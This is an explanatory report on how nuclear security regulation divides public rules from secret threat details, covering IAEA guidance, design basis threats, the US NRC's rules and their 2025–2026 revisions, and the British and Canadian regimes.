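# Public security rules and secret threat details in nuclear regulation, and what such a split would mean for frontier AI

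## What does nuclear security regulation publish, and what does it keep secret?

Nuclear security regulation consists of the laws, rules and supervision that governments use to try to prevent theft of nuclear material and attacks on the plants that hold it. (Accidents belong to nuclear safety, a separate field.) In practice, it centers on physical protection, which includes the guards, barriers, alarms and procedures at a site. Anyone can read the treaty, the international recommendations and usually the national regulations, but only a small group can see how strong an attacker a given plant must be able to defeat, how the plant plans to do it, and where its defenses might fail.

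Governments agree on nuclear security guidance through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018) distinguishes the danger that someone will remove nuclear material to build a nuclear explosive from the danger of sabotage with radiological consequences. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) counts hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in 22 countries, across weapons programmes and civilian use. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 power plant in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

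Responsibility starts with the state, which passes laws, gathers intelligence and decides which agency does what. The regulator turns the laws and intelligence into requirements and checks that sites meet them. The licensee (the "operator" in IAEA texts) is the company or body licensed to run a facility, and it designs and operates the protection. The IAEA writes guidance and sends review missions to countries that ask for them, but it cannot order a plant to hire more guards.

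These parties produce documents that range from public to secret. The public baseline sets out duties, required outcomes and general descriptions of the attacker. The secret material covers exact attacker capabilities, a facility's weak points, its defensive plan and detailed test results. The design basis threat (DBT) falls between the two. It describes the number, skill, equipment and inside help of the attackers that a licensee's protection must be able to defeat.

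| Layer | What it holds | Who writes it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and international recommendations | Duties and principles common to all states | Governments, by negotiation; the IAEA with its member states | Anyone |
| National law and regulations | Who must protect what, and to what result; in some countries a general description of the attacker | Legislature and regulator | Anyone, as a rule |
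| Published guidance | Methods, definitions, blank forms | The IAEA and national regulators | Anyone |
| Threat assessment | Who might attack, why, and with what capabilities | Intelligence services, police, armed forces, regulator and other agencies | Government bodies with a need for it |
| Design basis threat | The attacker that a licensee must be able to defeat | An authority that the state names, in consultation with others | Those government bodies, and the licensees that must meet it |
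| Security plan | How one site will defeat the DBT | The licensee | The regulator, and licensee staff with a need to know |
| Known weaknesses and test results | Where protection has failed or could fail | The licensee, inspectors and test teams | The smallest circle at the site and the regulator |

The rows run roughly from most open to most closed. The order is inexact in one place, because a licensee has to read the DBT but may never see the threat assessment behind it.

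### The treaty and the recommendations

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the only treaty devoted to protecting civilian nuclear material. The original 1980 text dealt mainly with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended the treaty to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The IAEA's *Developing Regulations and Associated Administrative Measures for Nuclear Security* explains that Article 2A of the amended text requires each party to establish and maintain a legislative and regulatory framework for physical protection. The article also lists twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L, which parties must apply as far as reasonable and practicable.

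Two of the twelve principles create the split between public and secret information. Under Principle G, on threat, a state should base its physical protection on its own current evaluation of the threat. Under Principle L, on confidentiality, it should set requirements to protect information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise physical protection. A state therefore needs to keep its threat evaluation up to date and keep secret the parts that would help an attacker.

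A state also does not have to share its threat details with anyone abroad. Article 6 of the Convention, as reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets a party withhold information that its national law forbids it to communicate, or whose disclosure would jeopardise its security or the physical protection of nuclear material. A party that receives information in confidence from another must protect it. A government can therefore meet all its treaty duties without any other government or IAEA official knowing what its plants can withstand. A draft revision of the IAEA's guide to protecting nuclear information (IAEA, 2025) also cites Article 7 of the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism on this point.

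The Convention gives little practical detail, so states turn to a set of IAEA recommendations for it. Experts have called these recommendations INFCIRC/225 since 1975, after their number in the agency's series of information circulars. The current version, Revision 5, is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It is 57 pages long and free to download, and the IAEA describes it as reflecting "a broad consensus" among member states.

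Revision 5 recommends that the state specify which information needs protection and how much, using a graded approach (the more harm a disclosure could do, the tighter the control). Access should be limited to people who have been vetted for trustworthiness and need the information for their work. Information about possible vulnerabilities should be highly protected, and national law should include penalties for breaches. The recommendation covers "specific or detailed" information, so the general duties remain public. It does not define the phrase more exactly, so each state decides what counts as detailed.

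INFCIRC/225 is not binding on its own, but other instruments give it force. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper that predates Revision 5, cites bilateral agreements that make it the standard for nuclear material supplied under them. Many states refer to it in their own laws, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, uses it as the test of effective protection for certain exports, as the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) records. The United States is a member of the group, and its export regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, calls for written assurances from the recipient government that protection is at least comparable to Revision 5. American officials also use country visits and exchanges of information, and they judge the country as a whole. A public baseline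 therefore lets two governments trade under a common standard without showing each other their DBTs.

### From intelligence to an attacker on paper

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), number 10-G in the agency's Nuclear Security Series, is a public guide to how a government can turn scattered intelligence into a description of an attacker that engineers can design against. It distinguishes three documents that are easy to confuse.

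The national threat assessment is the broadest. In it, intelligence services, police, the military, ministries, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible adversaries. The IAEA guide lists twenty kinds of attribute to consider at a minimum, including group size, weapons, explosives, funding, computer skills, willingness to die and the potential to exploit insiders. The assessment describes adversaries but does not set out how an attack would unfold.

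The DBT is narrower, containing only the attributes that a licensee must design and test its protection against. The guide reserves it mainly for the cases with the worst outcomes, such as theft of the material most useful for a bomb or sabotage that could cause a large radiological release.

A representative threat statement is the simpler alternative for lower stakes. Officials develop it in much the same way but less rigorously, often with fewer agencies, and do not tailor it to a particular facility. The regulator then uses it to write prescriptive rules, which list the measures a licensee must install.

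The choice between the last two documents affects who knows the threat details. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator analyzes the threat without sharing threat information with licensees, and a licensee can comply by following the list. A DBT goes with performance-based rules, under which the licensee must work out credible attack scenarios, design protection that defeats them and describe the design in a security plan for the regulator to evaluate. The licensee needs the threat details to do this, so more people, including some outside government, hold them at the sites where a leak would matter most. The IAEA guide accepts this tradeoff because a DBT lets each site fit its protection to its own layout and gives greater assurance that the protection is sufficient. It also warns that the approach requires more skill and money from both regulator and licensee.

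To illustrate how a country makes a DBT, suppose its agencies identify a group of twelve militants with rifles, a smuggling ring with money and a contact inside a plant, and protesters with bolt cutters.

1. Officials screen the list. The protesters could not cause a serious release, so they drop out, and officials record why in case new information changes the answer. The militants stay in, even if the existing fences would stop them. The guide rules out that shortcut, because a licensee might later remove any fence that the DBT did not call for.
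2. They group the remaining adversaries into types. Each type has to be a believable combination of traits. Giving one imaginary attacker the worst trait of every group would not qualify.
3. They adjust for policy. Doubts about the intelligence, public confidence or worries in neighbouring countries can push the assumed capabilities up. Cost can pull them down. Suppose the twelve militants become ten.
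4. They tailor the result to particular facilities, taking account of location, design and local threats.
5. They hear comments from other agencies and from the licensees concerned, and the responsible authority settles the text.

At the third step, the number ten partly reflects a decision about how much protection a society will pay for, not just an intelligence finding. The usual practice is to keep both the decision and the intelligence secret.

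Setting the DBT's upper limit is another such decision. Some adversaries are too strong for a company's guards, so under the IAEA guide the state chooses a level of capability above which the main responsibility for the response passes from the licensee to the state. The DBT stays below that level. It therefore also divides the burden between private companies and public funds, again in a text that the public cannot read.

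A form at the back of the same guide shows this split most clearly. It is a model DBT with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed, and rows for numbers, funding, insider support, tactics, weapons, tools and cyber skills. The form leaves out the threat details. Where the size of the attacking force would go, it reads "Insert a number". The blank form is public, and each state fills it in secretly.

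### Why the line falls there

It helps to separate two matters: why each country writes its own description of the attacker, and why it then withholds the description.

Any state with a reactor needs a law, a competent regulator and a licensee with a plan, whatever its politics. But attackers differ from place to place in the weapons they can buy, the causes they fight for and the support they find locally, and national intelligence services hold most of the evidence about them. Threat details also need frequent review. The IAEA guide suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the DBT every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a significant event. International recommendations cannot be revised that often, because they need broad agreement among governments, which get 120 days just to comment on a draft.

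Regulators keep threat details secret partly because an attacker can adapt to what they publish. Earthquake hazard also varies from country to country, but governments can publish maps of it without changing the hazard. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* states more mildly that people planning a malicious act "may benefit from access to sensitive information". The guide on threats adds a second reason, which is to protect sources: "Some of this information and many of its sources need to be protected."

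These reasons carry different weight for different documents. Protecting sources is a strong reason to keep the threat assessment secret, because a detail about a group's plans could expose an informant. The reason to keep a camera's blind spot secret is that an attacker could use it. That reason is hard to dispute, since finding a site's weak points is the difficult part of planning an attack. Both reasons apply to the DBT, but protecting sources seems the weaker one, because officials have merged several groups into one type and adjusted it for policy, which removes much of the trail back to any single source. An attacker could still benefit, since a group that learned a plant had prepared for ten attackers (the invented figure again) would know to bring fifteen. That is a good reason to withhold the number, but a less obvious reason to withhold the general kind of attacker or the existence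 of a policy adjustment.

The IAEA's official definition does not settle such cases. It treats information as sensitive if its unauthorised disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss of use "could compromise nuclear security". The word "could" sets a low bar, so an official could cite the definition to justify withholding nearly everything about a site. The same definition could also support publishing the general description of the attacker and withholding only the figures.

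### The next revision

Governments are slowly rewriting INFCIRC/225, the international part of the public baseline. The IAEA opened a review in 2019, and over three meetings more than 100 participants from more than 60 member states considered whether the document needed changing. In late 2020 the agency's guidance committee recommended a limited revision. The IAEA's August 2024 plan schedules drafting from January 2025 to February 2027, comments from member states from July to October 2027, and publication of Revision 6 in the second quarter of 2029.

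Experts were due to discuss first drafts at the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications* in Vienna in October 2025. The agency's timetable has the text still being drafted at the end of 2026. Revision 5 remains the working standard in the meantime, and the programme for an April school run jointly by ICTP and the IAEA included it (ICTP, 2026).

The revision will probably change little about what is public and what is secret. Under the plan, drafters may make limited additions on insiders, computer security and emerging threats, but should avoid changing the document's structure or level of detail, because states value its stability. NTI wants a bolder text, arguing that recommendations without enough specifics read as aspirations and make a poor benchmark. It concedes, though, that overly prescriptive recommendations would not suit countries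 with different systems and threats.

NTI's most interesting proposal is that the IAEA's lower-level guides should state that every nuclear power plant, and every store of the most sensitive material, should be protected against at least a baseline threat: a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders operating as more than one team, collaboration between the two, evolving threats such as cyberattacks and drones, and plausible tactics that nobody has yet demonstrated. This assumes that some attackers are credible everywhere, which conflicts with the idea that threats are purely national. It would also add a minimum attacker to the public baseline without revealing any country's figures. But the description is vague. One government might read "a modest group" as four people and another as twelve, and an outsider couldn't tell which reading a plant had prepared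 for.

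## How does a secret threat become a rule that a US plant must meet?

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, decides what attacker a plant must be able to defeat. Agency staff study classified intelligence, and the commissioners who head the agency adopt a public rule that describes the attacker in general terms. Restricted documents give the figures. A second public rule requires the licensee to defeat that attacker. The licensee then submits a restricted security plan, which the NRC reviews, approves and inspects.

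### From intelligence to a vote

NRC staff have periodically reviewed the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that issued the current attacker rule, gives a detailed public account of the method. To decide how many attackers to assume, staff analyzed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years and compared the result with earlier analyses to look for a change in the long-term trend. They kept the few very large attacks in the data. They also studied known attacks on protected facilities, which are rare, and the manuals terrorist groups use to train for armed assaults.

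Staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. They do not look for the worst case, on the grounds that there is no limit to the attacks a person can imagine. Other federal agencies comment on the staff's results.

Deciding how many attackers a plant must prepare for takes considerable judgement. Several members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that the government's terrorism report for that year described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. The first interpretation gives four or five people per attack, and the second gives 19.

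The commissioners then ask which attackers a private security force could reasonably defend against. Guards at a power plant generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own, so the Commission considers it unreasonable to set a DBT that only military weapons could defeat. It left aircraft attacks out of the DBT because actively defending against them would take weapons such as ground-based missiles. Instead, it ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage. A 1967 rule, written amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, also exempts licensees from defending against enemies of the state. The Commission treats the two limits as separate because the DBT concerns what attackers can do rather than who sponsors them.

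Cost plays a less open role in the US system than in the IAEA's scheme, which allows cost to reduce the capabilities of the assumed attacker. Under a 1987 appeals court ruling, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the Commission may not consider economic factors when it decides what level of protection is adequate, and in 2007 it said it had not done so. It added, however, that it may consider relative costs when deciding how licensees should carry out particular requirements, which is the subject of the restricted documents. Choosing a cheaper way to meet a requirement is different from assuming a weaker attacker to save money, but outsiders cannot check that the Commission keeps the two separate.

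### The attacker in the public rule

The commissioners' decision appears in 10 CFR 73.1, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that has included a general description of potential attackers since 1979. The section now contains two DBTs. The one for radiological sabotage applies to power reactors and to Category I fuel facilities, which hold the largest quantities of weapons-usable material. The one for theft or diversion applies to the Category I facilities.

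The sabotage DBT describes a violent assault, or an attack by stealth or deception, by one or more groups through one or more entry points. The attackers have military skills and inside help, know which equipment to target, and are "willing to kill or be killed". They carry "suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons", along with explosives and incapacitating agents, and may arrive by land or water. The DBT also lists a land vehicle bomb, a waterborne bomb, "an internal threat" and "a cyber attack", each in only a few words.

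This list gives the types of attack but almost nothing about their strength. It leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the number of insiders. Someone who lives near a plant can still learn from it that the guards must be ready for a bomb on a boat but need not shoot down an airliner, and can argue with either choice.

The theft DBT shows how little the public text specifies. It is worded almost identically to the sabotage DBT, and the NRC treats the two legal requirements as the same. But licensees must do different things to comply with each, and those differences are classified by the agency and appear only in the restricted documents.

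### The restricted documents

Each DBT has an adversary characteristics document, which supplies details such as specific weapons and ammunition. Regulatory guides 5.69 (sabotage) and 5.70 (theft) explain how to apply the DBTs. Guide 5.70 is classified, and guide 5.69 contains Safeguards Information, the legal category for security details that are sensitive but unclassified. The NRC also withholds a technical basis document for the rule.

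To read Safeguards Information, a person needs clearance and a work-related reason. According to the NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), licensees may currently store and process it only on standalone computers and discuss it remotely only over technology that the agency has approved. While the 2007 rule was still a proposal, the NRC also showed drafts of the restricted documents outside the plants, to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. Public commenters, who were not shown the drafts, objected.

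The NRC maintains that the documents are unenforceable guidance and that 73.1 contains every legal requirement a licensee must meet. On that view, the number of attackers is not law. In practice, agency staff used the earlier restricted guidance to review and approve security plans, so a licensee that prepared for fewer attackers would presumably have trouble getting its plan approved.

Industry commenters wanted the NRC to incorporate the restricted documents into the rule by reference, which would have given them a say whenever the details changed. The Commission refused, partly because incorporation could have exposed the documents to public disclosure. Calling the documents guidance therefore helps keep them secret and lets the agency revise them without a new rulemaking.

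### From a duty to a plan

10 CFR 73.55 requires power reactor licensees to defeat the attacker. The licensee's program must give "high assurance" that its activities "are not inimical to the common defense and security" and pose no unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Specifically, it must protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. To do that, the site has to detect intruders, confirm that an alarm is real, and have guards intercept and stop the attackers.

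"High assurance" is a standard of confidence that the agency judges case by case, and the regulation assigns it no numerical probability. In 2016 the commissioners decided that it is functionally equivalent to "reasonable assurance", the term in the agency's safety rules, and that nobody should apply it with a "zero risk" mentality.

Section 73.55 also contains prescriptive rules, so the American system mixes the two approaches that the IAEA describes. The NRC currently requires a minimum level of lighting, clear zones beside certain barriers, a review of the security program every 24 months and at least ten armed responders at a site. Anyone can therefore look up the minimum number of defenders, but not the number of attackers they must face.

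The licensee starts by identifying target sets, the combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to cause a serious release. It then places barriers, alarms and guards to protect them, and sets out the arrangements in a physical security plan, a training plan, a contingency plan for responding to an attack and a cybersecurity plan. During the 2007 rulemaking, one commenter wanted a separate DBT for every plant because locations and surrounding populations differ. The NRC declined, and it applies the same attacker to all comparable facilities, leaving differences between sites to each licensee's plans. Under the IAEA guide, by contrast, officials tailor the DBT itself.

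NRC staff review and approve the plans. Inspectors later check the site, and mock attacks test whether the protection works.

### From the 2003 orders to the 2007 rule

Plants adopted the protection that 73.1 describes before the rule's present text was written. Following the September 11 attacks, the Commission reviewed its security requirements, consulted other agencies and the industry, and on April 29, 2003, issued orders that strengthened the DBT. Licensees had to rewrite their plans. They added guards, patrols, posts and barriers, checked vehicles farther from the plant, and screened employees more thoroughly.

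The orders bound only existing licensees. After some experience with the orders, the Commission decided to put their general features into a regulation that would also apply to future plants. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, petitioned the Commission for a DBT that would cover the abilities the September 11 attackers had shown, with a margin of safety. The group also wanted steel shields, which it called "beamhenges", around reactors to stop a jumbo jet. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 required the Commission to conduct a rulemaking on the DBT and listed twelve factors for it to consider.

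| Factor in the 2005 Act | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Added several groups, several entry points and willingness to die |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added a cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Large numbers of attackers in coordinated teams | Listed the ways in which attackers may divide; kept the number restricted |
| Help from several employees | Removed wording that referred to a single insider |
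| Suicide attacks | Added "willing to kill or be killed" |
| Threats from water and air | Added boats and waterborne bombs; left out aircraft |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons; kept bomb sizes restricted |
| Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the facility | Added knowledge of specific equipment and locations |
| Fires, especially long ones | Treated fire as a result of an attack; relied on separate orders about damage |
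| Attacks on spent fuel shipments | Relied on a separate order and planned another rule |
| Emergency planning around facilities | Dealt with it outside the DBT |
| Theft or diversion of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

Congress had told the Commission to consider these factors, but the Commission pointed out that this did not oblige it to write any of them into the rule. It received 919 comments on its proposal. About 820 favored shields called beamhenges or something similar, but the Commission rejected the shields. It credited the comments with only one change, the explicit mention of a cyber attack. The final rule took effect on April 18, 2007, four years after the restricted requirement for existing plants. The Commission expected those plants to need no changes to their approved plans, since the 2003 orders and an earlier one had already imposed the substance of the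 rule.

The new text is more specific than the old in some places and looser in others. The sabotage DBT used to describe an attack by "several persons". The rule now requires a licensee to handle attacks by a single group, several groups, groups combined with individuals, and individuals entering separately. But the old rule also covered weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons, which set a public upper limit. The Commission cut this to "including", so automatic weapons became an example. It also dropped the reference to an individual insider. It said it made both changes because it wanted flexibility in defining the threat.

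### How the details can change

Under the 2007 notice, the NRC may revise the adversary characteristics documents without amending 73.1 or holding another public rulemaking, "provided the changes remain within the scope of the rule text". It could, for example, double the number of attackers or assume a larger truck bomb. Adding an attack by airliner, which the text does not cover, would seem to need a new rule.

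This limit constrains the types of attack much more than their strength. "Suitable weapons" could describe a wide range of arms. The Commission's test of what a private force can reasonably handle puts some upper bound on them, though that bound could rise if guards gained access to better weapons. About the only minimum a reader can work out is that "multiple groups" implies at least four attackers, if a group means at least two people. The agency could therefore quietly weaken the assumed attacker as well as strengthen it.

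The Commission also accepted a procedural limit on changes to the restricted documents. The NRC's backfit rule normally requires the agency to analyze new demands on existing plants before imposing them. Measures that define adequate protection are exempt from this analysis, but the agency must still document its reasons. A commenter on the proposed rule argued that changes to the restricted documents should meet the same test, and in the 2007 notice the Commission agreed that changes prompted by a changed threat would need a documented evaluation. That gives later inspectors a record to examine, but it helps the public much less because an evaluation based on intelligence is likely to be restricted too.

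### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how such a change could affect a plant. An intruder has to pass three alarms on the way to a target, and guards need 240 seconds after an alarm to intercept the intruder. An alarm is useful only if the attack will take at least 240 more seconds.

| Alarm | Chance of detection | Seconds left | In time? | Seconds left with better tools | In time? |
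|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 600 | Yes | 500 | Yes |
| Second | 0.7 | 300 | Yes | 200 | No |
| Third | 0.9 | 120 | No | 120 | No |

At the start, only the first two alarms sound early enough for guards to interrupt the attack. The first misses the intruder with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.3, so both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The chance that guards interrupt the attack is therefore 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The third alarm is the most sensitive, but it doesn't raise this chance because it sounds too late.

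Now suppose that officials revise the adversary characteristics document to assume better cutting tools, which save the intruder 100 seconds at a barrier between the second and third alarms. The second alarm now leaves the guards 200 seconds, which is too little time to interrupt the intruder. Only the first alarm still gives them enough time, so the intruder's chance of getting through uninterrupted rises from 6 percent to 20 percent. The fence, the alarms, the guards and the text of 73.1 and 73.55 have not changed.

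The licensee could get back to 0.94 by moving guards closer, so that they need only 200 seconds, or by adding a barrier that takes the intruder another 40 seconds to cut. Either would cost money, and the reason for spending it would appear only in the restricted plan. An outsider also couldn't tell whether the NRC would have accepted 0.80 as "high assurance".

The calculation assumes that the alarms fail independently. That would not hold if an insider switched off two of them, and 73.1 expressly includes insider help. The guards must also defeat the attackers after interrupting them. If they win nine out of ten fights with the assumed group, the revision in this example lowers the chance of defeating the attack from about 0.85 to 0.72. If the revision also added attackers, the guards would win fewer fights and the chance would be lower still.

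### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now rewriting much of the public text. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency, through Executive Order 14300, to overhaul its regulations and to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

Part 53, a new framework for licensing reactors of any design, took effect on April 29, 2026 (NRC, 2026). The NRC developed it in response to an earlier statute. NEI Magazine (2026) reports that it is the first new reactor licensing framework since 1989 and that designers may use risk analysis to determine their security requirements. An applicant under Part 53 may follow 73.55 or a newer section, 73.100, which is more flexible because designers of new reactors can build security in from the start.

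The larger change for existing plants is still a proposal. In June 2026 the NRC published a proposed rewrite of 73.55 and related sections, which would also let new applicants under the older licensing rules choose 73.100. The agency estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Plants that comply with the present rules could keep their current arrangements. A separate NRC proposal from April, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), covers other radioactive materials, not power plants.

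Comments on the June proposal were due by July 27, but the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave commenters more time. On October 28, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order, which implies that the security rewrite was still pending.

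The most important part of the division between public and restricted text would stay the same. The NRC describes no change to the general description of the attacker in 73.1, and plants would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize threats. "High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance" throughout, but given the commissioners' 2016 decision, this should change little. This is the reverse of the timing example, because the public wording would change while the duty stayed roughly the same.

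The proposal would change more in the prescriptive rules. It would delete the minimum of ten armed responders and let each licensee work out how many it needs. Some could rely partly or wholly on police or other outside responders, although a plant that relied on them alone would first need the Commission's approval. The change would replace one of the few public numbers in the system with a separate figure for each site, in a security plan that the public cannot read.

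The proposed rule would move detailed requirements for barriers and access control out of the regulation and into guidance, as voluntary considerations. The NRC does not specify in the notice which guide they would go into, and that determines whether the public could read the new versions. The agency issued fifteen draft guides with the proposal and withheld two of them as Safeguards Information, one on contingency plans and one on physical protection programs at power reactors. The second seems a likely place for the material on barriers. If it goes there, the new versions of details that anyone can now look up would be restricted. The agency argues that the public did not need either draft in order to comment, because most of the revisions in them only align the guides with the proposed rule.

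Safeguards Information would become easier to handle. Licensees could view it on networked computers if the system that stores it has suitable security controls. They would not need to ask the NRC before discussing it over commercial products that meet a federal encryption standard. The agency considers the present restrictions too strict for unclassified material and for a DBT that focuses on attackers other than states. It also wants to help reactor designers, who need the information early to build security into a plant. Access would remain limited to cleared people.

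A less obvious change would give the restricted figures more influence than they have now. The proposal introduces "achievable" target sets, roughly those that the DBT attacker could destroy or disable, causing a release above the dose limits. A licensee that adopts the new approach would be exempt from the rest of 73.55 if it can show that its reactor has no such sets, without counting on guards, alarms or operators to prevent the release. Some other security rules would still apply. The secret description of the attacker now determines how strong a plant's defenses must be. Under the proposal, it would also help determine whether some new reactors need armed guards at all. A neighbor who wanted to dispute the answer would need to know what tools and explosives the NRC had assumed.

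## Do other countries draw the line in the same place?

Like the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany keep the details of the assumed attacker secret, but their public rules describe that attacker in less detail than the American rule, 10 CFR 73.1, does. Britain and Canada have been replacing rules that list required measures with rules that set required results, which affects how much an outsider can learn about a site's defenses.

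### Britain

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves the security plans of Britain's civil nuclear sites and inspects the sites against them. Its inspectors judge the plans using ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), a 103-page document that anyone can download. ONR moved away from prescriptive regulation with the first edition, in March 2017. Licensees now have to show that their protection achieves a defined outcome, and they largely choose how to achieve it.

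Lancaster University's *Independent Review of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Security Assessment Principles* calls ONR's new approach a significant departure from earlier national and international approaches, which focused on prescription. That seems a little strong, since the American rule already combined a required result with a list of measures. ONR says it made the change because licensees had become much better at managing security since formal regulation began in 2003, and because the new approach makes it clear who is responsible.

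ONR's public account of the threat mostly describes what attackers might try to do. They might steal nuclear material, possibly in small amounts over time, to build a crude bomb or a device that exposes people to radiation or scatters radioactive material. They might also sabotage a site or a shipment, or obtain information that would help with theft or sabotage. ONR counts insiders among the most serious threats to the industry. But its public account does not set out attackers' weapons, vehicles and tactics as 73.1 does, so readers learn very little about the attack a site has to withstand.

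In Britain, a ministry issues the DBT, not the nuclear regulator, ONR. In the 2022 principles this ministry is the business department, BEIS, which the government broke up in 2023. Officials draw on assessments from bodies such as the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, review the DBT every year and revise it every three years. ONR therefore judges plans against a threat that another body has chosen. The advantage is that ONR cannot lower the threat to let a weak plan pass. ONR expects licensees to supplement the DBT with their own threat intelligence and to prepare for emergencies more severe than the DBT.

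ONR removed thirteen annexes from the public edition. They cover topics such as how to categorize sites for theft and sabotage, what outcomes their protection must achieve, which clearances are mandatory and how to arrange visits. ONR gives the annexes to people who can show that they need them and can protect them. The legal category is Sensitive Nuclear Information, which ONR classifies as Official, Secret or potentially Top Secret.

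The restricted annexes made up about 6 percent of the original documents by length. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's estimates of what regulation costs business, listed 92 pages of principles, 526 pages of technical guides and 40 pages of annexes in an opinion (RPC (2017)). But much of the public text depends on the annexes. Anyone can read that a security function belongs in the top category if it has to achieve "Fortified posture for Outcome 1 or 2", but the tables that define the postures and outcomes are in the annexes. Outsiders therefore cannot look up the outcomes, even though Britain calls its regime outcome-focused.

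The licensee has to argue that it meets them. A guide from the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, describes the task as providing claims, arguments and evidence, and ONR's *Guide for Smaller Dutyholders to the Application of the Security Assessment Principles* also covers claims and arguments in its treatment of the security case. An invented example shows how this works:

- **Claim:** Armed police will stop intruders before they reach a store of nuclear material.
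- **Argument:** An alarm sounds at the fence, the barriers behind it take intruders seven minutes to pass, and the police need five.
- **Evidence:** The licensee supplies alarm tests, timed trials on the barriers and records of police exercises.

An inspector can challenge any part of this argument. For example, the police might have known about the exercise in advance, or the alarm might fail in fog. The most important question is probably which tools the licensee used in the barrier trials. That choice depends on the attacker assumed in the DBT, so someone who obtained the whole argument but didn't know the assumed attacker could not judge it properly.

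Licensees may depart from the published principles if they can show an equivalent result, though ONR may then examine the plan in more depth. A plan should identify weaknesses, describe how the licensee will correct them and record improvements it considered but rejected, so the plan would be as useful to a thief as to an inspector.

Companies seeking approval for a new reactor design publish edited versions of their security reports. The public report for the UK HPR1000 (2020), a reactor design proposed for Britain, lists a separate document that interprets two sets of threat assumptions, the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities (Planning) Assumptions and a Cyber Design Basis Threat. The public issue of Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Case Chapter 32 Generic Security Report* describes how the company tries to build security into the engineering from the start. Outsiders can use such reports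 to follow the method and learn the names of some restricted documents, but they can't test the result.

### Canada

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) replaced Canada's public rules more recently. Its *Nuclear Security Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2025) took effect on October 30, 2025. The previous regulations had not changed substantially since 2006 and did not cover cybersecurity or drones. Facilities that already had a licence remain under the previous regulations until October 2027.

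The new regulations require the CNSC to describe the attacker, but they contain no description themselves. Under section 28, the CNSC must identify any person or group that may have the "capability, motivation and intent" to sabotage a high-security site or steal the more sensitive categories of nuclear material from it. The section does not mention guns, boats, bombs or inside help. The threats the CNSC identifies make up the DBT, and it must inform the licensees of high-security sites, which include nuclear power plants, of them.

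Licensees also help define the threats. Each must assess the threats to its own facility at least every five years, review the assessment every year and give the results to the CNSC. A high-security site must take into account both the DBT and any further threats in its own assessment. The regulator therefore learns about local threats that a single national document could omit, and the required level of protection depends on two restricted documents by different authors.

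Licensees must train every nuclear security officer on the DBT, but reactor vendors and companies applying for a first licence do not receive it. During consultation, industry asked the CNSC to share it with them so that they could plan for the threat early in the design. Industry also complained that the threats in the existing DBT did not match the new requirements. The CNSC made no change to the regulations in response and referred both comments to a separate review of the DBT, which is not a statutory instrument. It therefore put the new public rules into force while it was still reviewing the secret DBT behind them.

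Four regulatory documents supported the old regulations. Two are classified, one on armed response forces and the other on security systems and devices. The CNSC lists both as published, but only people with a valid need to know may read them. The CNSC also limited the 2017 consultation on the systems and devices document to such people, according to its *Document History of REGDOC-2.12.1, High-Security Sites*.

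In 2022 the regulator said it would explore declassifying the two documents. CNSC's *Proposals to Amend the REGDOC 2.12 Nuclear Security Series* would also remove specific fence heights and let licensees demonstrate that other designs work, so any declassified version would not show outsiders the old heights.

The replacement guidance is not finished. In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Changes to Regulation of Cyber Security for Canadian Nuclear Facilities and Activities*, Sladek, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that the CNSC was still updating it. The CNSC's *Regulatory consultations* page lists the consultations on both new security documents as paused. The delay matters because the CNSC left important details to the guidance, including the radiation thresholds that determine which parts of a plant are vital areas that need extra protection.

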